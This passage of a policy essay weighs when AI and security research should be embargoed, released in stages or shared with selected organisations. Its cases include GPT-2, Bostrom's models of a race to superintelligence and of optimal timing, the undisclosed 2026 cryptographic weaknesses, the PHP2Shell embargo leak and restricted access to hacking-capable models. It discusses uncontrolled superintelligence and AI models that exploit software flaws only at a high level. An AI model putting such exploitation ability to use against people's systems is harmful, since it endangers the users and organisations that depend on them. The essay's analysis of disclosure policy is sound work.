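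Estimates of Δp, the reduction in the probability of harm, depend on beliefs about how well restriction works. Suppose two reviewers agree that misuse would do $10 billion of harm and that an embargo would cost $36.9 million. One thinks the embargo would give banks time to prepare and lower the chance of harm by one percentage point, which makes it worth $100 million. The other thinks criminals will soon get the method elsewhere, so the embargo would lower the chance by only 0.1 points and be worth $10 million. The first reviewer would therefore support the embargo and the second would oppose it, even though they have the same goals.

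Evidence could help settle such disagreements, but so far it is mixed. Wartime secrecy orders, backed by the threat of prison, hid American inventions for years, but other companies matched and published the kind of method behind OpenAI's o1 within about four months.

Whittlestone and Ovadya reasoned that if much more dangerous systems were coming soon, the field should develop careful publication practices early, even if the systems of 2019 didn't require them. If such systems were a long way off, the effort would be less valuable. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 support the expectation that those practices would be needed. That is a reason to have procedures ready, but it doesn't help decide whether to withhold a particular paper.

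### Whether slower AI is a loss at all

The calculations so far count faster research as a benefit. But some people fear that companies will build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control it. If faster progress makes that more likely, part of L is negative, and withholding a paper could be worthwhile even if no criminal could use it.

In 2017, Bostrom thought that almost any increase in openness would do good in the near term, because existing techniques would spread sooner and at little cost. His main worry was the final stage of a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front. If the leader in a close race then needs six more months to install and test safety controls, it can't take that time without letting a less careful competitor overtake it. The same problem arises if the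 controls make a system a hundred times slower. The more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

In Bostrom's analysis, the main danger of publishing is that it brings followers closer to the leader. He considered this more important than any effect of openness on the speed of AI development, which he expected to be modest. The evidence from o1 suggests that secrecy gives a leading company a head start of some months, about as long as the pause in his example. But a head start improves safety only if the company uses it for safety work. If the company uses the time to release products sooner or extend its lead, the public loses access to the research without getting a safer system.

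Bostrom also saw long-term advantages in openness. It makes it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself, and it lets outsiders look for dangers that a developer has missed. He thought developers could fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, since abilities are easier to test objectively. Sharing safety techniques seemed clearly good to him, as long as it didn't reveal too much else. He was more doubtful about sharing algorithms and code, at least late in the race to build advanced AI. Early on, he thought it might do little harm, because the knowledge would spread anyway before the final stage. That argument has become weaker now that AI systems do much of the leading companies' research.

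Whether speed is good also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so if superintelligence could greatly reduce deaths, even a short delay would cost many lives. But if future generations count equally, a small increase in the risk of human extinction could outweigh all those deaths.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he considered only the interests of people already alive. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone now alive will die without some radical advance in medicine.

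In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would stop ageing and raise this to 1,400 years, the figure for someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that superintelligence instead kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The inequality holds for any risk below about 97%. This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

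The choice also isn't simply between now and never, because safety research can lower the risk while people wait. Bostrom therefore calculated how long to wait. Let p₀ be the risk today, r the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the present yearly death rate (1/40) and m₁ the death rate after success (1/1,400). The best delay in years is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, launching at once is best. Suppose safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at 5%, waiting loses more lives than it saves. If it starts at 20%, the best delay is about eight months, and if it starts at 50%, about nine years.

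Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a sufficiently capable system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly towards that point and then perhaps pausing before full deployment, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't derive a publication policy from this, but if he is right, there is a case for publishing freely until late in the race and then keeping the last methods private, so that the leader can pause without being overtaken. Bostrom notes that the leader's advantage is currently only a few months. He also warns that a badly designed pause could push research into secret programmes or towards less careful developers, and a badly designed publication rule might do the same.

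The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for rushing ahead, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The main weakness of the paper's model is that it gives no weight to the people who would never live if humanity died out. Bostrom's earlier work had shown that counting those people can make even a very long delay worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. When he posted the paper on a forum, he explained that he had planned to analyse that perspective too but had set it aside and might never do it. The paper therefore shows how much people now alive could lose from delay, but not whether delay is right overall.

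### Keeping research private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, believes superintelligence would very probably kill everyone if anybody built it with present methods. In November 2018, it announced it would keep its research private by default. Staff would publish a result only after explicitly deciding to, usually because they expected publication to help safety.

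MIRI studies how to make AI safe, the kind of work Bostrom most wanted developers to share. It argued that people who understood AI well enough to control it might also learn to build it sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be able to pursue any idea without first asking whether publishing it would be safe.

Critics objected that withholding research would slow MIRI's allies more than the developers it feared. AI safety was a small field that relied on the quick exchange of ideas, and MIRI couldn't know which outsider would have solved a problem that its own staff could not. Large companies and governments are better at keeping secrets and at using any that leak. A group that publishes little may also struggle to attract donors and recruits. Staff who have to protect hundreds of minor ideas may become careless with the few important ones.

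The best reply is that secrecy doesn't have to be perfect. A determined government might obtain MIRI's ideas, but most AI researchers have no spies, and they can't use ideas they never see to speed up the field. This argument holds only if MIRI's ideas are important enough to affect the field, which outsiders can't judge without seeing them.

Nate Soares, who announced the policy as MIRI's director, later praised DeepMind for similar restraint. Writing on a forum as So8res after GPT-4's release, he suspected that DeepMind had deliberately stopped promoting its progress towards human-level AI and had left some of its research unpublished. He thought this probably hurt the company in the AI race and deserved credit. But he was guessing at DeepMind's motives, and he said he would have preferred it to stop advancing AI altogether until researchers understood far better how to control it.

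Soares regretted that DeepMind had published Chinchilla, a 2022 paper on how to divide computing power between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. Developers who followed the paper could train better models for the same money, which clearly benefits a university with a small budget but, in Soares's view, also brings a catastrophe closer. No estimate of the paper's effect on research could settle this disagreement, because one side would count that effect as a benefit and the other as a harm.

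Current and former staff gave a commercial reason for DeepMind's later restrictions. Soares's argument could still hold, since keeping a method secret could slow competitors whatever the motive. But a company that withholds a method for commercial reasons will usually keep using it, so his argument works only if the delay to everyone else matters more than the company's own progress.

### When faster science is worth the danger

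In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy tried to put both sides of such a dispute into one model. He asked whether stopping all science for one year would make the world better off. The danger he considered came from biology rather than AI. Further research may eventually let small groups engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones, and he calls the time after that point the "time of perils".

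Clancy introduces the model with a parent who can delay science by one year. The delay would spare the child one year of danger, but it would leave the grandchild slightly poorer and shorten the grandchild's life. Let d be the yearly chance of dying from an engineered virus, and U the value of one lifetime. An extra year of danger costs 2dU, because if the child dies, the grandchild will never be born. If a year of science raises the value of the grandchild's life by a fraction x through income and y through health, the parent should let science continue when:

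2dU < (x + y)U

Clancy estimates that a year of science eventually raises incomes by 0.25%, which makes x about 0.125%. He credits science with a little over half of the steady rise in life expectancy, which makes y about 0.26%. The two sides are then equal when d is about 0.2%.

His full model covers the whole world's population and includes long delays. He assumes that, on average, research takes 20 years to produce new technology and another 54 years to reach a typical person. The dangers arrive much sooner, after about 15 years, because a virus made in one country can spread everywhere within months. He also assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, and he at first leaves out everything after such a change. These assumptions all count against science because its benefits come later than its dangers.

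Clancy estimated the size of the danger using a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions) debated before giving final answers. The table shows his results from the version of the model that treats health more realistically.

| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of death from engineered viruses | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
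| Good done by $1 of science, compared with giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 | 68 times | 48 times |
| Added yearly chance of human extinction | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Value of the long-run future above which a pause is better | About 19,000 years of present world wellbeing | About 95 years |

Excluding extinction, science is worthwhile under either forecast. The break-even value of d is about 0.13% a year, or more than ten million deaths a year at today's population. The experts' forecast, the higher of the two, is about three million deaths a year.

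Extinction can reverse the answer, because it would also destroy everything people might enjoy after the present era. Under the experts' forecast, a pause is better if that future is worth more than about 95 years of the world's present wellbeing, and many people would value it at far more. Under the superforecasters' forecast, the future would have to be worth more than about 19,000 years. The simpler treatment of health raises these thresholds to about 470 and 91,000 years. The answer therefore depends on which forecast of a very small probability is right and on how much the distant future is worth.

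Clancy trusts the superforecasters more, and puts the chance that they are right at about three in four. In the tournament, the people who best predicted other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Those who worried most about AI also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, which suggests that they are generally pessimistic.

Even if the experts are right, a pause might not help. Scientists may already have published everything an attacker needs, in which case a pause would take away the benefits of science without delaying the danger. Faster science might also produce defences sooner and so shorten the dangerous period. Clancy gives each possibility even odds, which leaves a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction.

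Clancy acknowledges that a 6% chance could still decide the matter. Suppose there is a 6% chance that faster science adds the experts' risk of extinction, and that otherwise it adds none. By his formula, the break-even is then roughly 2,000 years of present wellbeing. Anyone who expects humanity to flourish for 10,000 years should therefore prefer the pause, unless the chance that faster science would lower the risk offsets this. Clancy declines to do this calculation because he distrusts models so far removed from experience. This is reasonable, but it means that his support for faster science depends partly on his judgement about when to stop calculating.

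Clancy recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals, each with its own policies. Withholding a few dangerous papers fits this advice better than slowing all research, provided reviewers can identify the dangerous ones. But the mathematician John von Neumann wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that attempts to keep military science secret work for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that a few years of secrecy could be quite valuable if advanced AI might arrive in that time.

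## Delays, staged release and limited sharing

A laboratory can usually restrict only part of a result, or restrict all of it for a while, to try to keep most of the benefit of publishing without losing much of the protection that restriction offers.

| Form of restriction | Benefit it keeps | Protection it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Embargo | All of it, but later | Lasts until the date arrives or word leaks |
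| Staged release, with the less risky parts first | Whatever people can do with the early parts | Time to watch for misuse before the riskier parts come out |
| Announcement without details | A warning | Attackers learn that a method exists but not how it works |
| Structured access, which lets chosen or registered people use a result without handing it over | Whatever those people achieve with it | Lasts as long as the users are trustworthy |

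Let P be the expected harm that complete secrecy would prevent (Δp × H in the earlier formula) and L the benefit it would cost. If a partial restriction keeps a share k of the benefit and gives a share g of the protection, its value compared with full publication is:

gP − (1 − k)L

Complete secrecy is worth P − L, the value of the protection minus the benefit lost. Suppose L is $36.9 million, as in the six-month example, and a partial restriction keeps 80% of the benefit and gives 60% of the protection. If P is $50 million, the partial restriction is worth $22.6 million and complete secrecy $13.1 million. The partial restriction is the best choice whenever P is between about $12 million and $74 million. If P is below that range, the laboratory should publish everything, and if P is above it, the laboratory should keep the whole result secret.

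### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening for a page or more, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others online. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company therefore withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights, but released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model.

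OpenAI called its limited release of GPT-2 an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It also wrote that the techniques behind the model were so basic to AI research that nobody could control this kind of work without slowing the whole field.

*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported at the time that academic language researchers reacted mostly with annoyance. Many said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse their models.

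The first public version of GPT-2 was 8% of the full model's size, according to MIT Technology Review. OpenAI released a version about a quarter of the full size in May, a half-size version in August, and the full model in November. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would build something similar, and whether anyone was already misusing the smaller version. Meanwhile, it let four American research institutions study the full model under a legal agreement.

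Much of the work on defences came from outsiders. One group, which built Grover, worked on detecting machine-written news, and another released GLTR, a tool that helps people spot generated text. OpenAI supported such work by publishing about 250,000 samples of text from each size of GPT-2 under each of its sampling settings, so researchers could study the full model's writing before they could run it. This seems a particularly good form of partial release, because samples help researchers design detectors without giving spammers a model that writes on demand.

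By August, OpenAI had found that machine-learning detectors were right between a little over 90% and about 95% of the time, and did worse once somebody had adapted the model. It thought a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If machines wrote 1% of a million posts, a detector with 95% accuracy would catch 9,500 of those 10,000 posts but also flag 49,500 posts by humans, so about five in six of the posts it flagged would be by humans. At 99.9% accuracy, about one in eleven would be. During the delay, defenders learned that detection alone wouldn't solve the problem, but they didn't get a working defence.

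OpenAI couldn't keep others from building the model either. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some kept their versions private. Connor Leahy, who had planned to publish his, argued after talking to OpenAI that GPT-2 itself wasn't very dangerous but that somebody would eventually build a system that was. Laboratories would then need to be able to ask for time without others rushing to undercut them. (A year later he helped found EleutherAI.)

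The two Brown University students published their version in August. Neither had a background in language modelling, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, so copying GPT-2 did not require rare skill. Their release shortened the public's wait for a model of this size from nearly nine months to about six.

Nobody has measured how much was lost during those months. The smaller versions were good enough for a code-completion program, a public website where anyone could try the model, and several research papers on dialogue. By August, the chip maker NVIDIA had trained a GPT-2-style model more than five times as large as OpenAI's. Those who lost out were probably researchers who needed the strongest model and could not afford to train one. Their loss seems modest, because OpenAI had published the method and they could begin with a smaller version.

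The benefit of the delay is just as hard to establish. OpenAI found no malicious use of the versions it had released by August, and no obvious wave of GPT-2 propaganda followed the full release in November. Perhaps the full model would have done little harm in February either. But the delay produced some evidence about the risk. Researchers at Cornell showed readers GPT-2 news articles that a person had selected for quality, as a propagandist would. In one group, 72% of readers considered the articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*.

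GPT-2 now looks very modest. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar topics only about half its attempts were reasonable. It had 1.5 billion weights, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has more than 600 times as many. With hindsight the warning was out of proportion to the model, and such warnings do harm if people take the next one less seriously. Still, fairly little was lost by trying out staged release, and a modest model was a good one to practise on.

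### A warning that names no algorithm

The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 were more serious, and the two companies disclosed far less about them. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, but named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

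Even with only this much information, defenders can list the cryptography in their systems and begin replacing it with NIST's new quantum-resistant standards. On 2 December, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to do this, and eight technology companies endorsed its advice. Speed matters because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack becomes practical. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own planned switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

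But defenders can't tell which systems to fix first. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries break the affected standards or only weaken the assumptions behind them. A bank with a thousand systems but only enough engineers to convert fifty this year would choose differently in each case.

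Filippo Valsorda, an engineer who maintains widely used cryptographic software, tried to work out from the NSA's advice which algorithm it had left unnamed. The agency told organisations to look out for certain algorithms, including all but two sizes of elliptic curve. Elliptic-curve cryptography protects much of the web. The list included the popular 256-bit curves but not RSA, and the agency accepted RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that the attack probably didn't need a quantum computer.

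Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the matter and gave broader advice. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes him as telling people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He later retreated to telling people to follow the NSA's guidelines, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026). On Valsorda's reading, an engineer whose equipment can't yet handle the new signatures could reasonably use RSA as a temporary replacement, but Prince's original advice was to assume that RSA was affected too.

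It is hard to give useful advice while withholding the name, because attackers can also learn what is weak from any advice precise enough to follow. If Valsorda is right, keeping the name secret protected little, although the method could still be very hard to find. If he is wrong, engineers who trusted him may be replacing the wrong systems first.

The silence also caused harm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cryptocurrencies fell sharply as investors tried to interpret the warnings, and that a US official felt the need to say that "people don't need to hoard food". Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information by speaking. The people best able to correct a rumour therefore couldn't do so. He also fears a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one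 and could knock important systems offline.

The companies may still have been right to withhold the attack, because a working method would help attackers throughout the years that many organisations need to replace their cryptography. The case for withholding the names of the affected algorithms is weaker. Naming them would let every defender set priorities, while an attacker would still have to find the mathematics. Rival laboratories would also learn where to point their own models, which is a real risk now that AI can do this kind of research. The companies noted that American laboratories aren't the only ones, which adds to that risk but also means the secret may not last. Defenders should therefore get the most useful information early.

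### When word leaks before the fix

Software flaws are usually quicker to repair than weaknesses in mathematics, so an embargo on them can be short. In October 2026, an embargo on two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites, failed two days before it was due to end. The flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

On 11 August, the security company Calif reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which supports the programming language's development. OpenAI and two other security companies, Wiz and Trail of Bits, also found them. All four kept the flaws private while PHP's developers prepared a fix, and software distributors received it in advance so that their customers could update immediately.

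Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that rumours appeared on social media on 19 October and that Calif then mistakenly published a video of its attack working. Copies circulated after Calif deleted the original. The developers were still packaging the repair, so they couldn't release it immediately, but they brought the date forward by a day. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the notice in which the developers told users when to be ready, gave no details, and reserved the right to release sooner if the flaws became public.

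A few hours before that time, Chainguard, one of the distributors, published its repaired software. Attackers could then compare it with the old version to find the flaws, while most PHP users were still waiting for a fix. Chainguard's chief executive cited reports that attacks had already begun. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, but Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't hold up and that Chainguard made the wrong call. Each distributor in such an arrangement has a reason to protect its own customers first, even though doing so exposes the other distributors' customers.

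The result was alarming but not disastrous. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that Japanese banks did the same. By 22 October Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaw, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful ones. A week after the release, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and reached a network linked to the US government. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, still judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks.

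The embargo served most of its purpose even though it leaked. By the time the details spread, a fix existed that administrators could install within hours. If the same details had leaked in August, administrators would have had little choice but to shut down their sites or hope nobody attacked them.

A longer embargo would have had diminishing returns. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive the repair, however long the embargo lasted, some because they ran versions that PHP's developers no longer support. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) also reported that the developers had to complete part of the repair in November. Outsiders can look for such gaps only once they can read the repair.

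The history of one of the flaws supports setting deadlines. An audit had pointed to the flaw in 2024, but every possible repair had drawbacks and nobody knew how to exploit it, so work on a repair stalled and restarted for months. The work became urgent in August 2026, when researchers using AI showed what an attacker could do.

### Sharing with selected organisations

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from general use because of a large increase in its hacking ability. Anthropic had shown that the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software before others had a comparable model.

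Glasswing restricted access to a model, so it is only a partial guide to sharing a dangerous paper. Anthropic can monitor how its partners use a model and cut off anyone who misuses it, but it couldn't take back what a scientist had learned from a paper. The partners also learned little about how Anthropic had built the model, so the programme gave them a tool but added hardly anything to public knowledge.

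The head start probably amounted to months. In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI estimated that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering them. That same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Organisations outside the programme still benefited when a partner repaired software they used. A hospital running a partner's operating system, for example, would get the repair, but nobody would use the model to check programs the hospital had written for itself. Independent researchers also lacked access, so they could not test the developer's claims about danger or look for flaws that the partners had no business reason to seek.

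The PHP case shows the value of sharing restricted models with small open-source projects as well as with large firms, which are natural partners because they run important software and have security staff. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the flaws were found through Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI gave open-source projects access to its restricted security models. PHP's core team is small, and its members had too little time to settle on a repair in 2024, yet most of the web depends on their work. OpenAI also planned to reserve the strongest hacking abilities of its later model, Astra, for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

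Adding partners adds defenders but also people who might leak. If each organisation that knows a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in any given week, a secret shared with 50 organisations has a 61% chance of staying secret for ten weeks, and one shared with 200 has a 14% chance. The risk of leaks matters much more for a paper or an unrepaired flaw than for access to a model, because one leak of knowledge reaches everybody.

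### Keeping the cost of a restriction low

In 2019, after OpenAI announced GPT-2, the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil-society groups, held a dinner with the company to discuss publication norms. It then worked with OpenAI and others on questions that researchers could ask before publishing. The participants disagreed about how far to restrict risky work, so the Partnership's six recommendations, issued in 2021, cover how to look for risks but leave open when to withhold a paper.

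They ask researchers to report more about their work and to make it normal to discuss its consequences. They say research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise staff who identify harmful ones. They also say conferences and journals should consider in peer review whether papers engage with their possible consequences, and should set up a separate process for risky papers.

Early review is the most useful of these for reducing opportunity costs. If reviewers spend three weeks on a project while its experiments are still running, the review need not delay the finished paper. A separate review process at a conference is less promising because AI researchers often post their papers online before conference reviewers have read them.

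A laboratory that restricts a result can lower the opportunity cost by explaining why. OpenAI named the misuses it feared from GPT-2, so outsiders could study those misuses and dispute the danger. If a company gives no reason, outsiders cannot tell whether the reason still applies. Unannounced embargoes, like the one reported at DeepMind, have this problem.

The laboratory should also set an end date, after which it publishes unless it decides again to wait. In the earlier example with a 5% monthly chance of rediscovery, permanent secrecy kept the result from the public nearly four times as long, on average, as a six-month embargo. The date should depend on how long defenders need, and the laboratory should bring it forward if word leaks, as the PHP developers did. Anthropic and OpenAI have given a date for securing their own systems but none for publishing their methods. They could tie publication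 to the timetable for retiring old cryptography, which NIST has promised to revise.

Restricting as little as possible also reduces the loss to other researchers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-2 and DeepMind's description of AlphaFold 3 let other groups rebuild what the companies had withheld. This reduced the protection too, so a laboratory that faces a serious danger has to identify and withhold the particular step an attacker would lack. If it can't identify such a step, cutting details from the paper may inconvenience honest researchers without stopping anyone else.

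Finally, the people who can build a defence need access before the public. HAWK's designers had weeks to examine the attack on their scheme, and PHP's distributors had the repair before the release. The laboratory should choose these people for what they can repair, whether or not they are its customers, and let others apply. It won't know every defender who could use the result, which is another reason to keep the private period short.
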